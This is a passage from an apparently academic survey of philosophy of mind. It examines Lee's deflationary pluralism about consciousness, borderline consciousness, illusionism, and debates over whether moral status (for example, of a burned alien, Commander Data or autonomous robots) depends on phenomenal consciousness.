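A pluralist about alien realisations is comparing us with aliens, so she can accept much of what people ordinarily believe about consciousness, including that it stands out from everything else that goes on in human beings and from anything else we know about. Lee calls a property of this sort *locally outstanding*. A property is *globally outstanding* if it stands out from every consciousness-like property that any possible creature could have. Consciousness could be locally outstanding without being globally outstanding,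 because other possible creatures could have properties that are just as significant.

This view lets the pluralist explain why consciousness seems unique. When people compare their experiences with their digestion, or with the unfelt processes that keep them balanced as they walk, they may be right that nothing else in them is comparable. They are mistaken only if they conclude that nothing else could be comparable. A pluralist about levels can't give this explanation, because she thinks consciousness has equals inside the human brain.

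### Nothing in common

Lee says a pluralist needn't believe that all quasi-conscious beings share some important ingredient, and that this ingredient is what really matters. There may be no natural property, such as a certain functional organisation, that all and only quasi-conscious beings have.

All possible quasi-conscious beings have the property of *having some significant consciousness-like property*. Philosophers call this a second-order property because a being has it by having some other property. Beings can share it even if the first-order properties that give it to them aren't similar. For example, a violinist and a sprinter can both have an exceptional talent without having the same talent. Lee compares this to the property of having some fundamental property, which one particle could have because of its mass and another because of its charge. The only first-order property common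 to all possible quasi-conscious beings might be a long list of alternatives: this consciousness-like property, or that one, or another.

This is consistent with the definition of a consciousness-like state, which requires a role similar to the role of consciousness in humans. Two things can each resemble a third without much resembling each other, as red and yellow both resemble orange. A newborn baby resembles a human adult in its brain, and Data resembles one in his folk profile, so both could be quasi-conscious even if they have little in common. The pair is therefore a problem for superficialists but not for pluralists.

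### The parallel with personal identity

Lee models his position on Parfit's view of personal identity, although Parfit himself thought that it could never be an empty question whether a creature was in great pain. People tend to think of death as a deep gulf between having a point of view on the world and permanent nothingness. They think of the difference between conscious and unconscious beings in much the same way, as whether the lights are on or off inside.

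Parfit argued that if a person's existence consists in certain physical and psychological relations between the stages of a life, there could be cases in which you no longer exist but have something just as good as continued existence. The standard case is teletransportation, in which a machine scans your body, destroys it and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Lee similarly claims that if consciousness consists in some complex physical or functional property, being unconscious may sometimes be just as good as being conscious.

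Lee points out that the parallel is limited, because Parfit was interested only in the practical and moral significance of personal identity, whereas a pluralist may be concerned with descriptive or epistemic significance.

The other limit is that Parfit offered a replacement for identity. He thought that psychological continuity and connectedness are what really matter. These consist in links such as those between an experience and the later memory of it, or between an intention and the action that carries it out. Someone who gives up worrying about identity can ask about these links instead. Lee doesn't claim that some other property deserves the outstanding place we have given to consciousness. A pluralist therefore can't replace the question of whether aliens are conscious with the question of whether they have some other single property. She has to consider each consciousness-like property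 separately.

Lee thinks that many reductive materialists would still side with Parfit about the wriggling insect. Papineau may help to explain why. In *Reply to Kirk and Melnyk* (2003), he suggests that many materialists believe their theory but disbelieve it at some more primitive level, like people who cross their fingers when a plane takes off. When we think about a pain in the ordinary way, we have or imagine something like the pain, which we don't do when we think about neurons. Papineau believes that people confusedly infer from this that descriptions of neurons leave the pain out.

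Papineau uses this to explain why even materialists find zombies possible, and he stresses that it is an empirical claim that may be true of some people and not others. It would also explain why materialists agree with Parfit. Someone who half believes that pain is an extra ingredient beyond the workings of a nervous system will expect an enormous difference between a creature that has it and one that doesn't.

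### Empty questions with definite answers

If deflationary pluralism is true, "Is it conscious?" might sometimes be an empty question. Lee uses "empty" in a sense that the philosopher Theodore Sider developed. An empty question can have an answer, but learning it wouldn't tell us where a significant boundary lies.

For example, suppose a government defines a mountain as any peak of at least 600 metres, and a surveyor measures a peak at 598. The peak definitely isn't a mountain. But the 600-metre threshold has no geological importance, so if the surveyor already knows the peak's height and what it is made of, she learns nothing important by finding out that it isn't a mountain.

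We want to know whether the burned alien is conscious because we assume that if it isn't, it has nothing as significant as consciousness. If the alien is quasi-conscious either way, this assumption is false. The answer might still be a definite no, but that wouldn't mark an important difference between the alien and conscious beings. Similarly, even if we can never find out whether lobsters are conscious, we may not be missing any significant fact about them.

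Lee says this only about problem cases, such as lobsters, certain robots and aliens, and some unusual human states. Discovering that a stone was conscious would still be astonishing, since stones don't appear to have any consciousness-like states. Whether the question is empty also depends on the kind of significance. For a doctor deciding whether to give the alien an anaesthetic, it is empty only if the alien's state is as significant *morally* as pain.

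Some questions in brain research could be empty too. Suppose neuroscientists had narrowed their search to a few consciousness-like properties and began to argue about which one is really consciousness. Lee suggests that this might not be a substantive question, and that they might do better to ignore it. They also couldn't hope to settle it by finding that one property was far more natural than the others. How any physical property could be consciousness would still be a philosophical puzzle, but Lee thinks pluralism removes part of it. Any physical property that we identify with consciousness will have many close relatives, so it seems arbitrary that this one should be so special, and pluralists deny that it is.

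### Borderline consciousness

A question can lack a definite answer without being empty, and vice versa. Schwitzgebel (2023) argues in *Borderline consciousness* that in some cases it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that there is something it is like to be a creature or to be in a state. These cases are like turquoise, which is neither straightforwardly green nor straightforwardly not green. They differ from faint or blurry experiences, such as picturing a speckled hen without picturing any exact number of speckles, which still definitely feel like something.

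Schwitzgebel argues by elimination. Either nothing is conscious, or everything is, or there is a sharp line between conscious and unconscious systems, or there are borderline cases. Even the first two options require a choice between a sharp line and borderline cases. Someone who thinks every electron is conscious must still say which combinations of particles are. If they all are, each particle in your body belongs to perhaps 10 to the power of 10⁷⁹ conscious systems.

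Someone who thinks that nothing is conscious will probably still want a word for what people have when they feel pain or see colours, and will face the same choice about it. Schwitzgebel calls this substitute "quasi-consciousness", by which he means a scientifically respectable property that is present in the standard examples of experience and absent from the standard examples of non-experience. His definition does not concern whether the property is as significant as consciousness.

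Schwitzgebel argues against a sharp line between conscious and unconscious by pointing out that most scientific theories base consciousness on something that comes in degrees. If it depends on sharing information across the brain, we have to ask how much sharing is enough, and even jellyfish and snails use nerve signals to coordinate whole-body movements. If it depends on flexible learning, we have to ask how flexible. Consciousness might still switch on suddenly, as water freezes at 0°C. But in some experiments, people's responses and brain activity have fallen between the usual conscious and unconscious patterns, and Schwitzgebel rejects a perfectly sharp transition.

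Many people find borderline consciousness inconceivable, as Strawson apparently does when he says that even the faintest experience is still experience. Lee agrees that faint experience is definitely experience, but he doesn't think reductive materialists should trust the intuition that the boundary is sharp. We can't imagine from the inside what it would be like to be indefinitely conscious, but the same is true of being unconscious, and many things are unconscious. Schwitzgebel replies that borderline cases are inconceivable only if we set too demanding a standard for conceiving of them.

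Lee thinks vagueness about consciousness would be very unusual. We know how baldness depends on hair and can recognise a borderline case when we meet one, but we could know every physical fact about a borderline conscious creature and still disagree widely about whether it was conscious.

Papineau and Schwitzgebel accept indefinite cases for different reasons. Schwitzgebel argues that it is vague how much of some graded property is enough for consciousness. Papineau, as Lee describes his view, argues that the word "consciousness" has surprisingly many candidate meanings, all equally natural and equally consistent with how we use the word. He concludes that the word is radically indeterminate, perhaps even defective.

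Whether Papineau's conclusion follows from pluralism depends on the kind of pluralism. Lewis thought that what a word refers to depends partly on how people use it and partly on how natural the candidates are. On his theory, if one candidate were highly natural, the word "consciousness" would tend to refer to it even if we used the word loosely. If consciousness stands out locally, there is such a candidate, and the possibility of aliens with equally natural properties doesn't make our word any less definite. If several levels of human organisation or several slightly different boundaries are equally natural, there may be no single property that the word refers to, and Papineau's conclusion is a more serious possibility.

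Pluralism doesn't imply that there are indefinite cases, however. If Williamson is right that "bald" has an exact boundary we can't discover, "conscious" could have one too. The question of whether lobsters are conscious could then have a definite answer and still be empty, because nothing important changes at the boundary. Schwitzgebel offers followers of Williamson a version of his view on which "conscious" works more like "green" than like a physics term for an electron's lowest energy state.

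Borderline cases also don't imply pluralism. Twilight is a borderline case of day, but noon and midnight are still very different. So someone could think that jellyfish are borderline conscious and also that consciousness matters far more than anything an unconscious being could have. Lee thinks the interesting metaphysical issue is always whether a question is substantive. Whether a question has a definite answer depends partly on how words get their meanings, which isn't directly about the world outside language.

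### Lee's master argument

Lee's main argument for deflationary pluralism has six steps. It is really a template, because "significance" can be descriptive, epistemic or moral.

1. If reductive materialism is true, consciousness is a complex physical property.
2. If consciousness is a complex physical property, we can't discover its nature just by having experiences and reflecting on them.
3. The significance of a complex property depends on its complex nature, perhaps together with the physical facts about the setting in which it occurs.
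4. So, if reductive materialism is true, someone who studies consciousness from the outside is better placed to judge its significance than someone who relies on having it.
5. From the outside, other consciousness-like properties appear as significant as consciousness, although they are different properties.
6. Therefore, if reductive materialism is true, we have reason to accept deflationary pluralism, even though it conflicts with what we are inclined to think when we reflect on our own experience.

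Step 1 only says what reductive materialism is, provided that "physical" also covers functional properties.

Step 2 works only if we can't find the definition of consciousness by reflecting on the concept. Some functionalists deny this because they think common-sense platitudes supply the definition. Papineau gives a reason to side with Lee. He imagines a woman who has lived in a black-and-white room and now sees a coloured sheet of paper for the first time, without being told its colour. She can think about "that kind of experience", but she can't work out by reflection what usually causes it or what effects it has, let alone which brain state it is. Papineau adds that this is no evidence against materialism. Similarly, a complete physical history of the world might not enable us to work out which person was Tully (another name for Cicero), but Tully was still a physical being.

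Step 3 is true only if significance depends on what a property is and where it occurs. If significance were a further fact, two properties with almost the same definition and the same setting could differ enormously in how much they matter, and step 3 would be false.

Step 4 does not follow from step 3 alone. Even if the definition of consciousness determines its significance, an observer who knows the definition must also be able to work out the significance from it, and having experiences must not give us special insight that the observer lacks. Lee accepts the surprising implication that a scientist with no consciousness could know better than we do what consciousness is.

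Step 5 has to compare consciousness with its rivals. Lee words the step in terms of quasi-consciousness, but that makes it trivial, because a quasi-conscious state is by definition as significant as consciousness. To be substantive, the step has to be about states identified only by their consciousness-like role. It needs to be true of only one such possible state, since a single exception would refute the common-sense view.

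Step 6 requires that a being that isn't conscious could have at least one of the equally significant properties. A superficialist will deny this about Data and the alien. The conclusion also covers only the kind of significance in steps 3 to 5. Lee defends the descriptive version, so anyone concluding that the alien needs an anaesthetic as much as a burned human does would have to defend those three steps again for moral significance.

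## The view that moral weight never rested on consciousness

If Lee's view extends to moral significance, a doctor treating the burned alien can't decide whether it needs an anaesthetic just by finding out whether it is conscious, and Lee names no other single property for her to look for. Other philosophers also doubt that moral significance depends on consciousness, but most of them propose something else she could check, such as how the alien reacts to harm, how its mind shares information, or whether it governs its own life.

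### Quasi-phenomenal states

*Illusionism* is the view that phenomenal consciousness does not exist but only seems to. Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, compares consciousness to psychokinesis. If someone seemed to move objects by thought alone, we could revise physics to make room for the power, explain it by known forces, or try to work out how the trick is done. Dualists take the first approach to consciousness and most materialists take the second. Illusionists take the third, trying to explain why introspection, our awareness of our own mental states, makes experiences seem to have a felt quality.

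Something real must produce the illusion. Frankish calls a property *quasi-phenomenal* if it is a physical, non-phenomenal property that introspection typically misrepresents as phenomenal. Quasi-phenomenal redness, for example, is whatever physical property typically leads us to represent an experience as having a reddish feel. He borrows Nicholas Humphrey's comparison to a real but ungainly object that looks like an impossible triangle from exactly the right angle.

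A quasi-phenomenal state isn't necessarily quasi-conscious in Lee's sense, because the definition of "quasi-phenomenal" doesn't mention how much the state matters. But if illusionism is right, no state has a felt quality, including human pain, so we can't rank our pain above the alien's state on the grounds that only ours is felt.

Strawson objects that if illusionists are right, nobody has ever suffered. Frankish (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, replies that Hippocrates denied that epilepsy was a divine affliction but accepted that people had seizures. Illusionists likewise accept that people are in pain, but think we are wrong about what pain is. An injury changes a creature's attention, expectations, desires and emotions, and this pattern of reactions embodies what the injury means for the creature. Frankish thinks that pain is really this pattern, and that pain in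 this sense can have all the ethical importance people attach to it.

Unlike Lee, Frankish keeps the common-sense idea that value depends on consciousness and changes only the account of what consciousness is. He can do this because he uses "consciousness" for the states that people ordinarily call conscious, whatever their nature. In *Not Disillusioned* (2016), he accepts Schwitzgebel's definition by examples, and suggests that the obvious feature the examples share might simply be that they dispose us to believe in felt qualities.

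Strawson replies that this merely attaches the word "consciousness" to something else. The epilepsy comparison seems weak here. The badness of seizures never depended on a god sending them, but many people think pain is bad because of how it feels. Someone who stops believing in the feeling needs a new reason to think the remaining reactions are bad. Quasi-phenomenal states could take over the moral role of consciousness, but only if a theory of value explains why such reactions matter.

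Which beings would qualify depends on whether they need to introspect. In 2016 Frankish suggested, very roughly, that a conscious subject is a system that represents its own mental activity and uses those representations to control it. That would probably exclude a newborn. In 2024 he placed consciousness in the processes that introspection monitors, and held that the monitoring only makes us believe in something more than those processes. On this view, a baby or the burned alien could qualify without introspecting, if injury affects enough of its mind.

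It is less clear how closely the reactions must match ours. Commander Data has all the reactions in the folk profile, but Frankish allows that fine details of the nervous system may matter because of what they do, in which case a being might need a detailed empirical profile. Derk Pereboom suggests that quasi-phenomenal properties might partly consist of intrinsic properties that underlie the causal powers of matter. This would exclude even more beings, because a being could react exactly as we do and still lack our quasi-phenomenal properties. Frankish sees no need for this suggestion, because we can explain why our experiences seem intrinsic by saying that introspection misrepresents them.

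### Why introspection may be a poor guide to value

Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism Still Under Threat*, argues that consciousness probably has no distinctive moral role, meaning that conscious states probably don't matter much more than the most similar unconscious states. He compares this to denying that men have special rights. Men do have rights, but not because they are male. Similarly, pain might matter a great deal without mattering more than its nearest unfelt counterpart.

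This is close to Lee's position, and Kammerer's argument doesn't require a replacement for consciousness either. But Lee compares consciousness with other properties and asks how deep a division in nature each marks. Kammerer argues directly about moral significance and about our grounds for believing in it. He assumes materialism, and also that introspection gives us a partly false picture of experience. His *argument from justification* then runs roughly as follows:

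1. When we are in pain, we seem to know at once that it is bad because of how it feels, without consulting any moral theory. This is a main reason why the special value of consciousness seems beyond doubt.
2. Introspection also makes experience seem non-physical, basic and immediately known.
3. If materialism is true, experience is not like that.
4. So introspection misleads us about the very states whose value it seems to reveal. The concepts we form through introspection carry the same errors, so intuitions that rely on those concepts are suspect too.
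5. Therefore, we have much less reason than we thought to believe that consciousness has a special value.

The argument removes a reason to hold the belief without showing that it is false, just as learning that a witness was drunk removes a reason to believe her story. Kammerer thinks the argument also applies to quasi-phenomenal states, which would undermine any attempt to transfer the special role of consciousness to them.

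His *argument from indeterminacy* is meant to show that the belief is false. If introspection misdescribes experience, our concept of experience must refer to whatever usually causes our introspective judgments, not to whatever fits the description. In humans, this might be both a functional property, such as broadcasting information throughout the mind, and the neural activity that does the broadcasting. The way we apply the concept doesn't determine which of the two it refers to. There would then be no fact about whether a being that broadcasts information without a cortex is conscious. But Kammerer thinks consciousness can have a special moral role only if there is usually a fact about which beings have it.

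### Dung's defence of sentience

Dung, in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, defends what he calls weak sentientism, the claim that consciousness makes its own contribution to value or moral status in at least some cases. He leaves open whether other things do too. He notes that almost all ethicists accept weak sentientism and that most of its critics are philosophers of mind.

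Introspection is one of his three reasons. He also argues that a creature in conscious pain has an interest in the pain stopping, and that frustrating someone's interests for no good reason wrongs them. Third, he compares cases. An operation is less bad under anaesthetic, and a locked-in patient's unhappiness is bad in itself, but no such worry arises for a patient in a coma.

Kammerer replies that weak sentientism is too weak to be worth disputing. It implies almost nothing about whether a felt pain is worse than a very similar unfelt one, which is what we need to know about the alien. This seems right, because even someone who thought the alien's state was exactly as bad as human pain could accept weak sentientism.

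#### Can our concept of consciousness settle the unclear cases?

To answer the argument from indeterminacy, Dung distinguishes two kinds of materialist. Both think consciousness is physical, but *type-B* materialists accept the explanatory gap and *type-A* materialists deny it. Type-A materialists hold that our concept of consciousness comes with a rough description that helps to determine what it refers to. The description "a clear liquid that freezes at 0°C" similarly helps us to pick out water, even though water is whatever has the chemical structure H₂O.

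The description of consciousness might say, for example, that people are usually conscious of the objects they report seeing, and that a machine that merely looks up its answers is not conscious. Dung thinks claims like these could single out one property if we also assume that there is usually a fact about who is conscious.

Kammerer has two replies. First, a concept can fail to refer to a single thing even if we assume that it does. He imagines meeting a man he calls Bob, who is really identical twins, Elias and Ernest, taking turns. He believes Bob is one person, but "Bob" still doesn't definitely refer to Elias or to Ernest. Second, widely shared beliefs about consciousness either fit both candidates or conflict with one another. Many people think that China's population, linked by radio, would have no collective experience, which favours the neural property. Many people also think they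 themselves would stay conscious if surgeons replaced their neurons with silicon, which favours the functional one.

These replies succeed against Dung's suggestion that common beliefs would single out one property. Dung's point about borderline cases is stronger. Any physical basis for moral status, such as having preferences or being rational, will have borderline cases, and ethics already has such cases. For example, a person might be obliged to give $10 a month to charity but not a million, and no exact amount marks the limit. But this only makes a modest number of unclear cases acceptable, and Kammerer expects a great many.

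Dung argues that we should prefer type-A materialism because type-B materialism, combined with the moral importance of consciousness, would leave too many questions of moral status unanswered. He doesn't try to prove that type-A materialism is true. Type-A materialists can also reject the second step of Lee's master argument. But if we learn what consciousness is from common-sense truths about behaviour and function, those truths may well imply that Data and the alien are conscious.

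#### Is introspection reliable about value?

Dung also denies that introspection is unreliable about everything. Even materialists agree that people can tell whether they are in pain or seeing a tomato. He suggests that introspection goes wrong only when it presents experience as non-physical. The judgement that a pain is bad doesn't present the pain that way. It amounts to something like "Whatever this is, it's really bad", which could be true whether pain is physical or not.

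Kammerer gives three reasons to think that this judgement is still in trouble:

- A belief that seemed almost certain is easier to damage than a modest one. A single mistake in the Bible should hardly worry a reader who expects it to contain some historical truth, but it should shake someone who thinks that every word is infallible.
- The badness of pain may seem so certain because we seem to know our pains immediately. If materialism is true, that is one of the things introspection gets wrong.
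- To support a special role for consciousness, introspection has to tell us that pain has a kind of value that unfelt states lack. This resembles the claim that pain is non-physical, because both set experience apart from everything else. Telling a pain from a smell does not.

Kammerer admits that his opponents could keep proposing other ways to separate reliable judgements from unreliable ones. He also leaves open how much justification is lost.

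A simpler problem for sentientists is that introspection doesn't let them compare felt states with unfelt ones. A person can notice that her pain is bad, but she has never introspected an alien's unfelt state to see whether it is less bad. So even if Dung is right that introspection is reliable about value, we can learn from it that pain matters, but not whether anything else matters as much.

Dung's comparisons of cases don't settle this either. A general anaesthetic removes a patient's feeling of pain, but it also removes most of pain's role, which includes making her worry, plan an escape or beg the surgeon to stop. To separate the two, we need imaginary cases in which only the feeling is missing, such as Chalmers's choice between saving a human and saving a zombie.

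The sentientist's strongest reply is that people still firmly judge that the human matters more, and that Kammerer has given no positive reason to think the zombie matters as much. Kammerer can answer that these judgements rely on the suspect concepts, but that should only make us less confident in the judgements. Materialists therefore have good reason not to be certain that the alien's state is trivial, but the argument doesn't show that the alien needs an anaesthetic.

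Kammerer's conclusion covers only the unconscious states most like conscious ones. It therefore applies best to beings that share our detailed empirical profile, such as Lee's empirical duplicate or the psychological version of the homunculus head. Data shares only our folk profile, so his states may be too unlike ours for us to learn much about him from the comparison.

### Access consciousness

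In *Consciousness Ain't All That*, Levy (2024) suspects that *access consciousness*, or something like it, accounts for most of the moral significance that philosophers attribute to experience. Information is access conscious if it is available to the person as a whole for use in reasoning, speech and action. This is a functional notion, unlike phenomenal consciousness. Lee does not think that one property common to all significant minds is what really matters, but Levy comes close to proposing one.

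#### A life without experience

One reason to value experience comes from a thought experiment by Charles Siewert. In Uriah Kriegel's version, God offers you a life of astonishing success on the condition that you lose all phenomenal consciousness. You would think and act as well as ever but feel nothing. Kriegel thinks this would be no better for him than being destroyed and replaced by a duplicate. He might accept to give other people great books and music, but not for his own sake.

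Levy isn't sure he shares this reaction, and he suspects it depends on a person's period and culture. Many scholars think the Greeks of Homer's time valued glory above life. Such people might have accepted the offer for their own benefit. But Levy admits that they might have fully understood the value of experience and thought glory was worth more. The example is a reason to be cautious about Kriegel's intuition, but it doesn't show that the intuition is wrong.

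#### Arguments that beg the question

Levy mainly objects that defenders of experience often point to something valuable that access consciousness could provide just as well. To argue that experience has a special role, they need to compare two minds that differ only in experience. Levy discusses several cases that make a different comparison.

Diane O'Leary argues that doctors owe patients respect because each patient's experience is private. Levy points out that his thoughts about giraffes are just as private until he tells someone, whether or not they feel like anything. Siewert and O'Leary also argue that each person's stream of experience is hers alone, and so irreplaceable. But a person's access-conscious thoughts belong to her in the same way.

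Gwen Bradford describes a prisoner who wants his children to flourish but can't find out whether they do. He would surely be better off if he were aware of their success. As Levy observes, the prisoner lacks information. The example doesn't show whether his life would go worse if he knew about his children but the knowledge didn't feel like anything.

Siewert also thinks that people take responsibility for what they say partly by having an experience of endorsing it. Levy imagines Donald, whose phenomenal consciousness comes and goes while the rest of his mind works normally. Donald makes several racist remarks, all of which fit his character and his considered views. It would be absurd to excuse only the remarks he made while he had no experience. Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, disputes on ethical, epistemic and neuroscientific grounds Levy's claim that responsibility requires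 only access consciousness. Donald is also a slightly awkward example because he is conscious for much of his life, so someone could hold that responsibility requires the *capacity* for experience but not an experience for every remark.

#### Mice and mantis shrimps

Levy also argues that experience alone can't explain why some beings matter more than others. Suppose any conscious being has a dignity that forbids us to sacrifice it for others' benefit. Mice are almost certainly conscious, so it would then be wrong to trap a few of them to protect grain that many people need.

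The view that richer experience gives a being more moral weight doesn't easily explain why we put people first, because nobody knows that human experience is the richest. Mantis shrimps have between 12 and 16 kinds of light-detecting cell, and humans have three kinds for colour. For all we know, the shrimps' visual experience is richer than ours, yet few people would save a shrimp before a person.

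The best sentientist reply is that consciousness may be necessary for moral standing without determining how much standing a being has. Intelligence could make a conscious human matter more than a conscious mouse, yet count for nothing in a being that isn't conscious. Levy's argument refutes the view that experience alone explains human dignity, but it doesn't refute this reply.

#### Can a zombie live well?

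Levy thinks a zombie's life could go well according to two of the three main theories of well-being. A zombie could have many of the goods on a typical list, such as achievement and some control over its own life, and it could satisfy many of its desires. Siewert objects that his zombie twin would want to feel the sun on its cheeks and never could. Levy replies that a life can go well even if some desires are never satisfied, as everyone's are, and gives the example that he will never play football for Arsenal.

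Siewert might also say that friendship has to feel a certain way to be worth having. Levy suggests that even this feeling might not need to be conscious, and cites people who can't recognise faces but still respond emotionally to familiar people. They can't use that response to tell who someone is, which suggests that they aren't aware of it. This is evidence that some emotional responses are unconscious, but it doesn't show that they make a friendship more valuable.

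The third theory, hedonism, is a bigger obstacle because it makes well-being depend on pleasure and pain. Levy finds most of his experiences faint, but pain is an exception, and he thinks it is bad at least in large part because of how it seems. This is the strongest objection to applying his view to the burned alien. He gives us reason to take the alien's knowledge, plans and relationships seriously, but much less reason to think that a burn is as bad for it as for us.

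On Levy's view, beings qualify for moral consideration if information is widely available within their minds. Lee's empirical duplicate probably has this kind of organisation. Data must have something similar, since he couldn't satisfy the folk profile if what he saw never affected what he said or did. So a being might qualify through either profile, although Levy thinks that in humans a global workspace makes information widely available. Kriegel imagines a planet of intelligent robots and thinks objecting to the dissection of a robot child while its mother begs for its release would be seriously confused. Levy suspects the dissection would wrong the robots as much, or nearly as much, as dissecting a human child would wrong a human family.

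### Autonomy without welfare

Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, suggests another basis for moral standing, the ability to govern one's own life. His example is Artemis, who may be an alien or a robot. She counts as autonomous because:

- she can decide what to do by reflecting on her reasons;
- her judgements about what is good, and about what she ought to do, are reasonably accurate and coherent, and they guide her behaviour;
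- she is good at finding out the facts that bear on her choices; and
- nobody has implanted her values by bypassing her control over her own mind.

None of this requires emotions, moods, pleasure or pain. Mogensen argues that without such states Artemis can't be better or worse off, because what is good for someone can't leave her emotionally indifferent. He imagines a lawyer who sincerely believes that life in a small town would be best for him, but becomes glum whenever he visits one. Mogensen thinks the lawyer is wrong about what is good for him.

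Some philosophers would reply that knowledge or autonomy is good for anyone who has it, however she feels about it. If they are right, Artemis has a welfare after all, which would be an additional reason to give her moral consideration.

#### Respect and killing

Mogensen's first argument is that many of our duties to other people aren't duties to benefit them. It is wrong to slip small amounts of meat into a vegan housemate's lentil stew, even if she needs the protein and will never notice. It is just as wrong if she avoids meat for the animals' sake rather than her own. We owe it to her to let her live by her own judgement. If this duty doesn't depend on her welfare, we could owe it to someone who has no welfare.

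The second argument concerns Vulcans, who are conscious but have no feelings. Mogensen agrees with Chalmers that it would be wrong to kill Vulcans for a trivial benefit, such as giving a hamster a huckleberry, but he doubts that their consciousness fully explains why. Like the blob that Smithies imagines on the ocean floor, an animal whose only experience is one low, muffled tone is conscious, but it doesn't seem to matter much more than an unconscious organism. Autonomy is a better explanation. It also fits our judgements about killing humans, since killing a happy young person does not seem more wrong than killing an unhappy old one, although the young person loses more.

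These arguments support the claim that a being without welfare can have moral standing, but they don't show that a being without consciousness can, because Vulcans and vegan housemates are both conscious. Mogensen is much more tentative about the second claim.

#### Autonomy and consciousness

A sentientist could say that autonomy deserves respect only in a conscious being. Mogensen worries that this resembles a prejudice, because we would ignore interference with one group that we condemn when it is done to another. But many people judge that zombies have no moral standing, and someone who trusts that judgement won't regard it as a prejudice.

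In *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, Smithies instead defends affective sentientism, denying moral status to both zombies and Vulcans. He argues that any explanation of why zombies lack moral status also excludes Vulcans. His view avoids drawing an arbitrary line between two equally autonomous beings, but it implies that killing a Vulcan doesn't wrong the Vulcan.

Mogensen himself raises the most serious objection. Artemis must be rational to be autonomous, and rationality may require experience. When a person looks out at a snowy garden, her reason for believing it has snowed seems to depend on how the garden looks to her. People with blindsight can often guess correctly about objects they don't consciously see, but they don't seem to have the same justification for believing the objects are there. If this is true of perception in general, a zombie has no justified beliefs about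 its surroundings and so isn't autonomous, however sensibly it behaves.

Blindsight is an imperfect comparison, because people with the condition usually have to be prompted to guess, while Artemis would use what she perceives confidently and without prompting. If people with blindsight lack justification, it might be because they don't use what they perceive in this way, rather than because they lack the experience.

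Autonomy might also guarantee consciousness for another reason. If consciousness consists in broadcasting information to the whole mind, Artemis may need it to weigh all her reasons. If it consists in being aware of one's own mental states, she may need it to reflect on her desires. If so, she would not be an example of an unconscious being with moral standing.

If autonomy doesn't require consciousness, Data could qualify because of his folk profile, provided his judgement is sound and nobody has manipulated his values. An empirical duplicate with only perception, selection and short-term memory would not qualify, and neither would a newborn, whose standing must come from its welfare. Nursing its wound and avoiding fire isn't enough for the burned alien to qualify, since many animals do that. It would have to be able to consider whether avoiding fire was worthwhile. Unlike Lee, Mogensen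 proposes a particular property, autonomy, but he treats it as one source of moral standing alongside welfare.

An autonomous alien would be entitled to refuse an operation, but it wouldn't follow that a doctor had to relieve its pain-like state. Mogensen thinks our duties to help people depend heavily on their welfare. We may have to give someone money for food, but not money to donate to her church, even if she cares more about the church.

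So the doctor still has to ask whether an unfelt state could make the alien's life go worse. Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, argues that if getting what one wants is good for whoever gets it, some beings that cannot be conscious probably have a welfare. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, argues that an unconscious being might have preferences but no welfare. If Veit is right, the doctor would need the alien's permission to operate but would have no reason, for the alien's sake, to give it an anaesthetic.

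## Whether the significance of consciousness can be judged from outside

Whether the burned alien's state could matter as much as pain depends partly on who is in a position to judge. Humans feel pain but know little about what it is physically, while a scientist who had never felt anything might know exactly what it is. In his master argument, Lee claims that if reductive materialism is true, the scientist is in the better position to judge.

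### A hidden nature

Suppose again that consciousness is neurons firing in step about 40 times a second. A woman with a headache doesn't notice any firing, and she could attend to the headache all day without working out the rate. Lee concludes more generally that if consciousness has a complex physical definition, we can have experiences all our lives without knowing which property consciousness is. To identify it, we would need words like "neuron" and "information", which an outside observer could use just as well.

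So a being without consciousness could learn the definition of consciousness and know better than we do what it is. Medicine offers a rough parallel. People with diabetes in the ancient world knew its thirst and exhaustion firsthand, yet a modern doctor who has never had the disease knows far better what it is. The parallel is imperfect because thirst is only a symptom of diabetes, whereas a headache is itself an experience. Someone with a headache knows what it is like, and the unconscious being apparently doesn't. A reductive materialist will say that the being lacks only one way of thinking about a property it already knows under another description.

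Lee is willing to start by presuming that our beliefs about the importance of consciousness are true. But he thinks that once we know what consciousness is, we should expect an outside examination to confirm those beliefs, and we should reconsider them if it doesn't.

### The impartial zombie observer

Lee illustrates this examination by imagining a super-intelligent alien scientist who has no consciousness. She never reflects on her own mental life from the inside, so mental states are purely theoretical to her, as quarks are to us. She knows everything about how human minds work and everything about the unconscious aliens who combine information without neurons.

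This observer can compare the property that combines information in humans with the one that does so in the aliens, and ask whether ours is much more significant. She can also describe the human brain at many levels, from its broad organisation down to its cells, and look for one that stands out as the level at which consciousness is found. Lee thinks it implausible, at least at first sight, that she would find special significance in humans or in any one level. His detailed reasons concern what consciousness explains.

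One might object that she would miss the glow because she has never been conscious. Lee answers that this overlooks why we consult her, which is that she knows what consciousness is and we don't. But this doesn't settle the objection, because someone can agree that she knows which property consciousness is and still doubt that this is enough to judge how much it matters.

If the observer is the best judge, we have a further reason to suspect that questions about lobsters or Commander Data are empty. An observer who knew every physical fact about them would know everything about them that matters, even if she still couldn't tell whether they were conscious. Block's reply to Lee in *Blockheads!* is titled "Geoff Lee's Hegemony of the Third Person", which refers to the authority Lee gives to the outside view.

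### Bottom-up and top-down methods

Lee uses what he calls a *bottom-up* method, in which we first find out what a property is and then judge its significance by its real definition. Someone who uses the *top-down* method starts from the conviction that consciousness is outstandingly significant, and concludes that whatever physical property consciousness turns out to be must also be outstandingly significant.

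If we call that physical property P, we can write out both arguments and put Pautz's argument against reductive materialism beside them:

- **Bottom-up:** P is not outstandingly significant. Consciousness is P. So consciousness is not outstandingly significant.
- **Top-down:** Consciousness is outstandingly significant. Consciousness is P. So P is outstandingly significant.
- **Pautz:** Consciousness is outstandingly significant. P is not. So consciousness is not P.

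All three arguments are valid, so we can't choose between them by logic alone. We have to decide whether we are surest that consciousness is important, that P is ordinary or that reductive materialism is true.

Top-down reasoning is often sensible. People knew that water was important long before they knew that it was H₂O, and nobody who learned its chemistry concluded that it was unimportant because it was just a compound of two common gases. But a scientist who never drank water could also discover that plants and animals die without H₂O. We can safely reason from the top down about water because an outsider can check the result, and Lee wants a similar check for consciousness.

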